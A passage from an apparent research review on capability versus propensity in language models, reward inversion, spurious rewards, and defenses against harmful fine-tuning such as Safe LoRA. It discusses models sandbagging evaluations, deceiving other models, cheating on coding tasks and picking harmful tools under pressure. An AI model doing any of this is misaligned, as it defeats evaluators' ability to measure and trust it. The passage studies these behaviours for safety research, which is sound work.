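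Puri and Prakash call the first component compression and attribute it to narrow training in general. It came early, removing 70% of the original difference in angle in the Llama model after 10 of 63 steps. At that point, the model still preferred the sound answer in over 90% of pairs. The second component, a small rotation, appeared only with harmful data. They don't claim that compression is necessary for the inversion. The DPO language models moved toward harmful answers while the angle between the two kinds of representation grew, in Llama from 19° to over 50°.

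The reward-centering term used in training may explain part of the compression. The team gave it a coefficient of 0.01, and in its common form it adds 0.01 × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² to the loss. The original Llama model scored sound answers at about +30. If the control's training answers scored similarly, the term would start at 0.01 × 60² = 36, far above the ranking loss, and training would mainly push both scores toward zero. The control's sound answers did end up near zero. Rerunning the control without the term would show how much of the compression comes from narrow training. The term explains the collapse in scores more directly than the collapse in angles, so it probably doesn't account for all of the compression.

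These runs also show why training can be asymmetric even when ranking is symmetric. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss has magnitude σ(-m), where m is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. With reversed labels, m starts near -37, so the magnitude is almost exactly 1. It is nearly zero with the original labels, where m starts near +37, so the same pairs would teach the model almost nothing about ranking.

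That is not evidence for the fourth reading. The study has no reward model that lacked the original preference for sound advice, so we can't know from it whether having that preference made the opposite one easier to learn. The team also did not train a language model on the inverted scores.

### Random and incorrect rewards

In mathematics, a program can replace the reward model by checking the final answer and giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced these rewards with worse ones. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding incorrect answers by 24.1, rewarding at random by 21.4, and rewarding any answer in the requested format by 13.8.

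The incorrect reward in the last result improved accuracy, but it was not the correct reward negated. Shao and colleagues had the model answer each training problem 64 times, kept the problems on which its most common answer was wrong, and rewarded only that wrong answer. They suggest that such answers often come from largely correct reasoning, and that the model still had to give a complete, readable answer to earn the reward.

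Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested an exact inversion by replacing the correct reward with one minus its value. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Inverting the rewards therefore flips the sign of every training signal and changes nothing else. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while inverted rewards made its performance collapse. Inverting the reward thus reversed its effect, as one would expect. The collapse isn't evidence that the model became skilled at making deliberate errors, since wild guesses also receive the full inverted reward.

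### Why random rewards sometimes help

The gains often failed to transfer to other models or to a newer exam. Shao and colleagues found that Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random or incorrect rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect of rewards other than the correct one ranged from a 0.4-point drop to only a 4.5-point gain on AIME 2025, an exam written after the model's training data ended.

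Shao and colleagues' explanation starts from the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code, without running it, in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. The team suspected a rule in GRPO that caps how much a word's probability may grow in one update. With a cap of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.85 could rise to 1.02, which is above the maximum of 1, so the cap never limits it. The cap often limits less likely words, so random updates would favor whatever the model already does. When the team switched the cap off, the gains were no longer reliable. In the revised version of their paper, they write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

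Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to leaked test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark released later, neither model did so for any problem. On the new arithmetic problems, random rewards gave no reliable improvement. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat format, which had lowered the untrained model's score. Part of the gains in *Neural Thickets* similarly came from repaired answer formats. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorized shortcuts.

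Neither explanation accounts for all the results. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that the cap's effect is too small to act as a useful signal, and report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that a stronger model loses less from random rewards because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, describes the question as open because the studies differ in prompts, caps and models.

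In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the answers alone decide the outcome. They used two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. They trained each version 16 times on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The problems were synthetic, so leaked questions can't account for the gains. With answers written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7, a difference that must come from the model being trained.

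### What coin-flip rewards measure

Random rewards are closely related to the second reading, in which a push and its reversal both raise the same behavior. Suppose a fair coin toss assigns each answer in a fixed set a reward of 0 or 1. Swapping all the zeros and ones reverses every training signal, and the swapped rewards are exactly as likely as the originals. Over many runs, the odd effects, which change sign under the swap, therefore cancel, and the mean gain is the average even part, which the swap leaves unchanged. By this measure, the later OLMo model has an even part of +13.7 points.

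The average for a pair can be positive even when only one member helps. The later model started at 13.5% accuracy, so a run could lower accuracy by at most 13.5 points but raise it by up to 86.5. This floor effect probably accounts for part of the result.

The averages also depend on a few lucky runs. With answers written by the earlier version, the later model gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run went from 13.5% to 80%. That run accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points, and the other 15 gained about 0.4 on average. The 13.7-point result depends less on a single run, since removing its best one still leaves 11.7 points. Choosing the best run requires an answer key, so peak scores overstate how well training without correct rewards works.

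The direct test would repeat each of the 16 runs with every reward swapped and count the pairs in which both runs improve. None of these experiments prompted a model to give wrong answers on purpose, before or after training, so they don't test the third reading for mathematics.

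## What the evidence implies for capability and propensity

When training lowers a model's accuracy, the model may have lost the ability to find right answers, or it may still find them but give wrong ones. Evaluators call the first a loss of capability and the second a change in propensity, and they can't distinguish the two from a single test score.

### How evaluators define and measure the two

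*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes propensities as what a system tends to do.

Evaluators cannot directly observe whether a model is trying, so they vary the prompts, tools and training and take the best result. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites tests by the evaluator METR in which better elicitation changed agents' measured capabilities much more than a change of model version did. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly notes that the worst behavior testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

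Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. More of a capability always helps, so the chance of success on a task rises steadily with it. With a propensity, both too much and too little can hurt. They give each task an ideal band from b₁ to b₂ and write the chance of success for a model with propensity θ as

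A · σ(a(θ - b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ - θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, a sets how sharp the edges of the band are, and A scales the chance of success to 1 in the middle of the band. If b₂ goes to infinity, a higher propensity never lowers the chance of success, and the formula reduces to the standard one for capabilities.

In one of their examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value. A reckless model takes the third and a very cautious one takes the first. On their scale of risk aversion, the ideal band for this question runs from -3 to 1. With their default sharpness, a model in the middle of the band, at -1, always succeeds, and moving it by 1.5 in either direction lowers its chance of success to about 75%. The two shifts change the propensity in opposite directions but lower success equally,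 so an experimenter who recorded only success would wrongly conclude that they did the same thing.

To estimate θ, the team wrote about 250 easy three-option questions for each of four propensities, so that lack of ability would seldom decide the answer. They then used system prompts at seven strengths to push twelve models toward either end of each scale. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the estimate of θ had a correlation of at least 0.9 with prompt strength. For introversion, only four of the twelve models reached that level.

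Adding propensities to capabilities also slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. On benchmarks the predictor had not seen, its score rose by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On new questions from benchmarks it had seen, the score rose by only 0.0015, which could easily be noise.

### Where the definitions blur

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), classes the ability to deceive as a capability and the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to deceive, as a propensity. But it also counts "lack of performance reliability" and a tendency to hallucinate as propensities, even though a model may be unreliable or make things up simply because it doesn't know enough.

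The code's definition of elicitation is harder to apply. It covers technical work to enhance both a model's capabilities and its propensities, so that evaluators can measure the full range of each. This makes sense for a capability, because evaluators want to know the best the model can do. But if an evaluator pushes a model hard enough toward deception, the result mostly measures how well the model responds to being pushed. That may still be useful for learning how deceptive someone misusing the model could make it, but it doesn't measure how often the model deceives in ordinary use.

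Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had the same problem with Llama 3.2, which stayed on the prudent side of a scale for answering beyond one's knowledge even when prompted to move the other way. They say the model may have resisted the prompt or may have been unable to follow it, and their measurements can't distinguish between the two.

### One body of knowledge, two kinds of score

In the four-option quiz from the first section, a model that knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses the rest scores about 70 when it tries to do well and about 10 when it tries to do badly. Once it knows 80 answers, it scores about 85 and 5, so the same learning improves both success and deliberate failure.

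Most tests don't tell us which of these the model is doing. Let K be the number of answers it knows and p the share of questions on which it tries to be right, and suppose that it tries to be wrong on the rest. It then gets pK of the known questions right and a quarter of the unknown ones, so its expected score is

pK + (100 - K)/4 = 25 + K(p - 1/4)

The table uses this formula for the last column and assumes that the model obeys when someone explicitly asks for right or wrong answers.

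| Change | K | p | Score when asked for right answers | Score when asked for wrong answers | Score with no such request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0.90 | 70 | 10 | 64 |
| More knowledge | 80 | 0.90 | 85 | 5 | 77 |
| Less inclination to be right | 60 | 0.50 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Both | 80 | 0.74 | 85 | 5 | 64 |

In the last row, the model has learned 20 more answers and become noticeably more inclined to sabotage the test, but its ordinary score hasn't changed. An evaluator could detect the learning from the two scores on request, and only then work out from the ordinary score that p had fallen.

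The formula also shows that more knowledge raises the ordinary score only if p is above 1/4. Below that, the score falls as the model learns more answers, because it can deliberately get more questions wrong. So more of a capability is sure to help only if we hold fixed what the model is trying to do, which is why the word "tried" matters in the definition.

A direction in weight space that added knowledge would improve a model's skill at both a behavior and its opposite. Moving backward along it would reduce both skills, so the sign would still matter.

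A model may not obey the request for right answers. The European code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Crude sabotage is easy to catch. Guessing on 100 four-option questions gives an average score of 25 with a standard deviation of 4.3, so a score of 10 is strong evidence that the model can identify many of the right answers. But a model that can identify 80 right answers can aim for any score from 5 to 85, including 25. Asking for wrong answers as well helps a little. The gap between the two scores equals K, the number of right answers the model can identify, if it obeys both requests, and is smaller if it disobeys either. Apart from noise and lucky guesses, the gap therefore never overstates K.

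### What a constant shift can bring out

If training mostly changes which existing abilities a model uses, its score before training is a weaker measure of capability than it seems. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested this in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* on 18 language models from seven families. They trained LoRA adapters and split what each adapter added to the activations into a part that was constant across inputs and a part that varied. On 17 tasks, such as science questions and sorting news articles by topic, the constant part alone kept 85% of the gain in accuracy and the varying part alone kept 61%, so the effects of the two parts overlap considerably on these tasks.

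They then trained only one vector per layer, which is added to the layer's output and is the same for every input. This "shift adapter" reached an average accuracy of 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the original models. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, it had about 43,000 trainable parameters, while LoRA had 9.2 million.

The vector is the same for every question, so it can't work out an answer by itself. Any difference between the model's answers to two questions has to come from the original, frozen layers. The authors conclude that the original model already had the expertise and that the shift gets the model to use it. Capability is defined as performance under the best elicitation, so the original models' capability was already at least 0.746, and training raised only their default performance. Some of the gain may have a more mundane source, such as learning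 to answer in the expected form, which also accounted for part of the gains from random weight changes in *Neural Thickets*.

Four traits, including answering in French and talking like a pirate, show most clearly that the shift can change how often a model does something without adding a new skill. The training examples came from the same model with a system prompt asking for the trait. The model could therefore already speak French, and the shift only made it do so without being asked.

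Ordinary steering vectors often failed to produce behaviors that the trained shifts could produce. Across nine behaviors, the trained shifts scored 0.68 and the best vector extracted from activations scored 0.17. Failing to steer a model into a behavior is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do it.

The result was weaker when the model was trained on an arbitrary rule. In one task, it had to replace the first letter of a text using a secret substitution. In another, it had to answer with a word that a fixed table assigned to that letter. Pretraining could not have taught these rules. The constant part of a LoRA adapter kept 74% of the gain on these tasks, compared with 88% on the traits and 92% on simple transformations such as repeating the input.

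Even 74% is surprisingly high, which complicates the conclusion. Shifts trained directly on the two arbitrary rules scored 0.80 and 0.86. A constant vector can therefore store a small table that the original model never had, so a shift's success doesn't by itself prove that the model already had the ability. The paper responds that the vector holds the table while the original model supplies the ability to use one.

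Two other experiments support these claims better. The first tested whether a simple linear classifier could read the answer to a rule from the untrained model's activations. In all 24 combinations of rule and model, a shift learned the rule only where the classifier could recover the answer. Neither the classifier nor the shifts could count vowels modulo 3. The shifts stayed near the chance level of 33% on that task, while a large LoRA adapter reached 52% to 55% on two models.

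In the second, they trained adapters on early checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B to make it answer in 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could produce 40 to 42 of the scripts, while a shift could produce only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift could produce 38 to 41. LoRA can apparently teach a model a new ability, whereas a shift mostly elicits what the model has already learned in pretraining. Evaluators who use fine-tuning to elicit a capability, as the European code suggests, could compare the two methods to check whether fine-tuning had found an existing ability or added a new one.

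### How far the shift can turn

Gröger and colleagues also tested how much the direction matters by rotating trained shifts while keeping their length. Over the nine behaviors, at least 90% of the gain remained after rotations of up to 34°, and half remained up to 50°. On the four traits, rotating toward the shift for another trait reduced the gain much faster, with 90% remaining only up to 13° and half up to 26°. At 90°, none of the gain remained. The score for the traits was 0.434 with the trained shift and -0.005 with the rotated one.

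The effect of a rotated shift depends mostly on how much of the original direction it keeps. A shift with m times its trained length, rotated by an angle θ, keeps m·cos θ of the original component. For the traits, the gain halved at 44° at trained length and at 70° at double length, and both leave about 0.7 of that component.

The largest reported rotation is 90°, with no results near 180°, where the shift would be reversed. Let c be the component along the trained direction. The 90° result can't show what reversal would do, because c is zero there, and odd and even effects are both zero at that point. A gain proportional to c and a gain proportional to c² also agree at c = 1, and their signs differ only when c is negative. At c = -1, the gain proportional to c becomes a loss, while the gain proportional to c² is the same as at c = 1. Most of the steering experiments that tested both signs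 suggest a loss.

Reversing these particular shifts would also provide little evidence about opposites. The scores for French, the pirate and the grumpy critic measure how closely the text matches an example answer, so they can show that a trait is absent but can hardly show its opposite, and French doesn't have one. The 17 tasks are more promising because, as with the negated image classifiers, accuracy well below chance would show that the model was avoiding right answers rather than just unable to find them.

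A second experiment would train a separate shift on deliberately wrong answers. If the original model can already tell right from wrong, this should work too. The model would then have a latent capacity for both behaviors, but a different shift would bring out each one. To test whether *one* shift improves both, researchers would have to apply the shift for right answers and ask the model for wrong ones. The model might be better than before at giving wrong answers on request, or the shift might make it answer correctly anyway.

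### Skill at deceiving and at resisting deception

Knowing the right answer is about the simplest skill that two opposite behaviors can share. Deceiving someone also takes other skills, such as making an argument they will believe. *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception* (Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse, 2024) was an early attempt to find out whether more capable models are better both at deceiving and at resisting deception. It used GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2. One model wrote an explanation arguing for the wrong verdict on a proposed answer to an exam question, and another read the explanation and then judged the answer.

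All the judges did badly. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70% to about 20%, below the 50% that guessing would give. Judges that were more capable relative to the deceiver switched to a wrong verdict slightly less often (correlation below -0.45).

Among the deceivers, by contrast, more capable models misled the judge less often, with a correlation of -0.87. Heitkoetter and colleagues suspected that this reflected willingness, because GPT-3.5, the most capable model, refused to argue for the wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases, compared with about 5% for the Llama models. When they removed these refusals from a hand-labeled sample, the correlation weakened to -0.46, with an uncertainty of 0.26. Much of what looked like lower skill was therefore lower propensity, but the corrected figure still doesn't show that more capable models deceive better. It is weak evidence about the effect of capability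 in either direction, because there were only four models and the most capable one also refused most often.

The instructions were also a problem because they told the deceiver that a wrong answer had "already been proven to be correct". A model that believed this was arguing in good faith. The experiment therefore measures how well models argue for false answers, which is one part of lying, but not whether they believed those answers were false.

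A side experiment more cleanly separates what a model tends to say from its ability to judge. Llama 2 13B called answers correct 93% of the time when a sycophancy vector was added and 8% of the time when it was subtracted, but neither version was conclusively better at resisting deceptive explanations.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

More recent evaluations distinguish false statements from dishonest ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, reports tests of dangerous capabilities and propensities in separate sections. Its only propensity test measures honesty and counts a lapse when the model's output contradicts the model's knowledge. A wrong answer that comes from ignorance lowers accuracy but does not count as dishonest.

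This definition makes the choice of denominator important. Suppose that, under some pressure, a model lies about 20% of what it knows. If it knows 60 of 100 answers, it gives 48 truthfully and lies about 12. After it learns 20 more, it gives 64 truthfully and lies about 16. Truthful statements and lies have both become more common, as the first reading of the claim requires, because the number of answers the model doesn't know has fallen from 40 to 20. The model is no more inclined to lie than it was before.

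Training may most commonly increase both opposites by making the model more capable without changing its propensity to lie. Whether this is a problem depends on the use. A user will get more lies per hundred questions, but also fewer mistakes. A researcher who wants to know whether training made the model less honest should measure lies as a share of the questions it could have answered truthfully, and that share would not change.

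### What a capability test leaves open

If two opposite behaviors draw on the same skill, a test of one also gives evidence about the other. A model that scores 85 on an exam could also deliberately score 5, so an evaluator who has measured its accuracy already knows roughly how well it could sabotage that exam. How likely it is to do so is a separate question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that proof that a system can do something is weak evidence about when it will try.

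Comparisons between models support this. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), a simulation of criminal tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided failure on similar shares of their turns (85.2% and 84.2%), but their rates of "over-harm" were 18.3% and 5.0%. Asking them about it afterward didn't help, because both refused at high rates under the stronger wording. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticizes more generally the use of questionnaire-style tests to infer agents' behavior. This is a reason for some caution about the personality scores from interviews and questionnaires in earlier sections.

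Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove capability from the comparison in *PropensityBench*. They gave each model a safe tool and a harmful one, told it that both would complete the task, and warned it against the harmful one. They then applied pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79.0% of cases under pressure, and across models this tendency was only weakly related to general capability. However, the safe tool always returned an error, so models were choosing between a safe tool that didn't work and a harmful one that might. The benchmark therefore measures how readily a model breaks a rule to finish a task, which is narrower than an inclination to do harm.

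Capability and propensity are hard to separate. When Sehwag and colleagues gave harmful tools innocent-sounding names, OpenAI's o4-mini chose them in 59.3% of cases instead of 15.8%, although the descriptions and warnings were the same. They attribute this to shallow alignment that relies on obvious cues. The model could also have failed to read carefully, in which case a more capable model with the same values would choose the harmful tools less often.

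One good reply to the argument from shared skill is that opposites don't always share as much as the exam suggests. Orgad and colleagues removed weights that models needed to write harmful answers, and the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the danger. Refusing and complying evidently use partly different mechanisms, so a model could get better at one while the other stayed the same or got worse.

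The other is that some training changes skill and rates together. The argument treats K and p as separate quantities, which is correct for a finished model, but the examples that teach a skill usually also show it in use. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded a model for cheating on programming tasks, it had to find cheats that worked, and it also came to cheat more often. Rewarding correct answers probably has a similar effect in the other direction, since it favors both knowing the answer and giving it.

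This second reply seems right, so "silent on inclination" is too strong when we know how a model was trained. If a model becomes better at deception after reading about the psychology of belief, the improvement is little evidence about whether it will deceive. If it becomes better because training rewarded successful deception, the same improvement on the same test is a reason to expect more deception. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart from the score alone, and needs the training record or a separate measurement of how often the model deceives when nobody asks it to.

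## Defenses that accept or reject updates by their direction

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, and sometimes on harmless ones, can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models would therefore like to judge an update without testing every customized model on thousands of prompts. Some defenses project the update onto a subspace taken from alignment training. Others score the update, or the data and rewards behind it, along a direction whose sign matters. A few push the model toward the unwanted trait during training so that it has less of the trait to learn.

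### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed an early projection defense. It needs no extra data or training, and treats each layer of a finished LoRA adapter separately:

1. Subtract the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's to get an alignment matrix V.
2. Build from V a matrix C that maps any update into the subspace that V spans.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the layer's update D and its mapped version CD.
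4. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace D with CD. Otherwise keep D.

The assumption is that an update with low similarity has moved away from alignment. On Llama 2 7B Chat, training on 100 harmful examples raised a harmfulness score from 1.06 to 4.66 on a scale of 1 to 5, and applying C to every adapted layer brought it back to 1.06. A more realistic test mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries and changed only about 11% of the adapted layers. Harmfulness fell from 2.63 to 1.30, and the summary score only from 50.7 to 49.8 (the model scored 34 before fine-tuning).

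It is unclear how much of this comes from direction, because C can also shrink the update. Hsu and colleagues used C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which is faster to compute than a true projection, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This C multiplies the part of an update along each of V's output directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the size of V in that direction. Suppose ‖V‖ is 2, spread evenly over 1,000 directions. Then σ² is 0.004 and the multiplier is 0.002, so C removes almost all of the update.

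The first result looks much like what deleting the update would produce. After the change was applied to every layer, the model almost matched the original on harmfulness (1.055 and 1.058) and general quality (6.34 and 6.31), and exactly matched it on the share of successful attacks. That is a good outcome when the training is purely harmful, but a control that deleted the update in the selected layers would show whether the subspace adds anything.

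If V is square and invertible, the slower, exact formula, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, equals the identity matrix and removes nothing. But it brought harmfulness down to 1.18, so in those runs V was probably close to singular or the computed inverse was inaccurate.

### Why a projection test ignores sign

Let P be an exact projection. The parts PD and D - PD are at right angles, so the inner product of D with PD is ‖PD‖². The cosine similarity between them is therefore

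‖PD‖² / (‖D‖ ‖PD‖) = ‖PD‖ / ‖D‖

The cosine between an update D and its projection PD is the fraction of D's length that the projection retains, so it is never negative. Replacing D with -D turns PD into -PD and changes neither length. Any test that uses only the retained length or this cosine therefore accepts both an update and its exact reversal, or rejects both.

The same is true of the faster C, because the inner product of D with CD equals ‖VᵀD‖²/‖V‖, which doesn't change when D is reversed. Reversing V doesn't change it either, so Safe LoRA would make the same decisions if the labels of the aligned and unaligned models were swapped.

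In the extreme case, D = V repeats the whole alignment change and D = -V undoes it. With the exact projection, both have a cosine of 1, while a signed comparison of D with V itself gives 1 for the first and -1 for the second.

A defense meant to keep a model's behavior fixed should block movement both ways along a direction, so it doesn't need the sign. The sign matters when a defense treats any update inside the subspace as safe. When Ponkshe and colleagues tested filtering by the leading alignment directions, it reduced math ability and harmfulness together.

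### Other projections

Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update inside an alignment subspace, while *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) does nearly the opposite and keeps the part outside a safety subspace. Li, Si and colleagues collect a layer's outputs on about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses, find the main directions of those outputs, and insert a fixed matrix that removes these directions from whatever the adapter adds. They do this because they found that ordinary LoRA training disturbs the model's safety features. Simple classifiers that separated safe from harmful exchanges in the original Llama 2 7B Chat lost more than 10 points of accuracy in every layer after fine-tuning.

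*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) projects each training update onto input directions in which a layer's activations on harmful prompts hardly vary. If the columns of X are the activations entering the layer on those prompts and D is the projected update, then DX stays close to zero and the layer's response to them barely changes. The method ignores the update's sign, so it blocks changes that would make the model safer as well as ones that would make it less safe. It also covers only prompts whose activations resemble those in X.

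Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrink the suspect parts of an update instead of removing them. They find the main input and output directions of V and split each update into four blocks, according to whether its input and output sides lie inside those directions. They keep the block that is inside on both sides and multiply every other block b by

1 / (1 + E_b/E_ref)

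Here E_b is the block's squared length, and E_ref is the squared length of the fully inside block plus 5% of the total. Suppose the fully inside block has 20% of the total squared length and the fully outside block has 40%. Then E_ref is 0.25 of the total, and the outside block shrinks to 1/(1 + 0.40/0.25), or about 38%, of its length. Reversing an update doesn't change its squared lengths, so an update and its reverse get the same multipliers.

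The table compares several defenses after training on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful ones. It shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the score for following instructions, which the training was meant to improve. RESTA is a task-arithmetic method that adds a safety vector to the weights, so it does depend on the vector's sign.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, attacks | Llama, instructions | Gemma 3 4B, attacks | Gemma, instructions |
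|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| LoRA, no defense | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 | 81.6 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| RESTA | 5.2 | 66.5 | 6.5 | 63.6 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed on Llama with the same threshold. Li and colleagues had already criticized it for depending on such settings, but their own method did poorly on both models, possibly because it had only 64 safety examples in this test. RESTA restored most of the safety but left both models worse at following instructions than before any fine-tuning, so using a direction's sign doesn't guarantee that a method changes only safety.

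CSULoRA did best, but its own developers ran the tests, using one random seed and an automatic search for refusal phrases. None of the compared methods shrank the whole adapter by a constant factor, so it isn't clear how much of CSULoRA's advantage comes from choosing the right blocks and how much from making the update smaller.

A subspace from a separate LoRA safety adapter might interfere less with useful learning than the ones Safe LoRA and CSULoRA use. Both methods usually take V from the developers' own aligned models, which contain much more than safety training. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, the similarity between the weight changes from safety training and the original weights' main directions was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

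### The cost on harmless tasks

A defense that runs on every customer's update will mostly process harmless updates. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested Safe LoRA on harmless training in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. For each method, they trained with several settings and picked the version with the highest task accuracy. The table shows accuracy on math and science questions, and the percentage of responses to 1,840 unsafe prompts that a safety classifier judged harmful.

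| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Harmful, LoRA | Harmful, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, math | 35.8 | 32.7 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Llama 8B, math | 68.5 | 67.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 4B, math | 72.8 | 79.1 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 8B, math | 76.8 | 81.6 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama 1B, science | 55.4 | 47.4 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Llama 8B, science | 74.1 | 69.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 4B, science | 75.3 | 76.8 | 14.2 | 8.3 |
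| Qwen 8B, science | 77.7 | 75.9 | 5.7 | 9.7 |

Safe LoRA lowered accuracy for both Llama models on both tasks, by as much as eight points, but raised it in three of four cases on Qwen. In two of the science runs, the model gave harmful responses more often after Safe LoRA than after ordinary LoRA. The individual differences are weak evidence, because the harmfulness rates are small and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the choice of safety benchmark could reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe.

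Some of the apparent safety gains are not improvements in safety. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen 4B began answering unsafe prompts with a single letter. The classifier labeled many of these meaningless answers harmful, and the harmful rate reached 49%. With Safe LoRA the rate was 6%, probably mostly because the answers were more coherent.

### Scoring data and weights with a sign

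An inner product does change sign when an update is reversed, and several defenses rely on one. *GradShield* (2026) scores training examples before fine-tuning and excludes those most likely to damage safety. Let g be the gradient of the training loss on one example, and q the gradient of a safety score measured on separate probing data. A training step of size η changes the weights by -ηg, so the safety score changes by approximately

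-η(g·q)

The step makes the model less safe if g·q is positive and safer if it's negative. A filter that checks this sign can remove harmful examples while keeping ones that improve safety, which a test of retained length can't do.

Screening with a persona vector (a steering vector for a character trait) applies the same idea to activations. It runs a training answer through the model, projects the activations onto the vector, and subtracts the projection of the model's own answer to the same question. If the training answer projects at 4.0 and the model's own answer at 1.5, the difference of +2.5 suggests that training on the first answer will push the model toward the trait. The subtraction corrects for topics that raise the projection whatever the answer says.

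Contrastive weight monitoring, described earlier, scores a finished update by its cosine similarity to a contrastive direction, so nobody has to find a prompt that triggers the bad behavior. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* points out that a single, possibly unreliable score is hard to act on. The paper's method may also recognize only the kinds of misalignment that people already know how to demonstrate, and would miss bad behavior that arises from a model's reasoning at run time.

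Subtracting one fine-tune from its opposite gives a direction that can show which way a new update moves the trait, as in the two-weight example. Based on the earlier split of the neuroticism adapters into shared, trait and run-specific parts, the difference between one neurotic and one calm adapter would have a cosine of about +0.065 with a new neurotic adapter and -0.065 with a new calm one. Averaging four such pairs cancels some of the run-specific noise and raises these to about +0.11 and -0.11. These cosines are small, but those between random vectors with millions of entries would be below 0.001 in magnitude. Harmless fine-tunes of the same model are harder to tell apart from these adapters because they share much more than random vectors do.

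A signed score works only if its direction still means the same thing on new data. Earlier results give some reason to doubt this, since some steering vectors detect a trait well but move behavior the wrong way. The gradient score also measures only the first-order effect. If a model is already at its safest, q is zero and every example scores zero, yet the argument by Springer and colleagues implies that any step along a sensitive direction makes the model less safe. In that case, measuring how far the update moves along sensitive directions, regardless of sign, is more informative for a defender.

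### Recognizing an adapter's training objective

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested whether a program can tell from an adapter's weights what the adapter was trained to do. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. Ten "healthy" adapters were trained to imitate the preferred answers in a human preference dataset. Another eight were trained using DPO with the harmlessness preferences reversed, and six with the helpfulness preferences reversed. Most of the rest were converted from steering vectors.

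For each layer, he measured the update's size, how evenly it was spread over its singular directions, and how closely its leading output directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. On adapters held out from training, a simple classifier perfectly separated every pair of categories, including the two kinds of DPO adapter.

That last comparison is the most informative because both kinds of adapter used the same training method. But the held-out sets had only two to five adapters per class. The DPO adapters also shared a random seed and differed mainly in the number of training steps, so the classifier may have learned to recognize particular training runs. Adapters trained with new seeds and new examples would test whether it had learned the objective.

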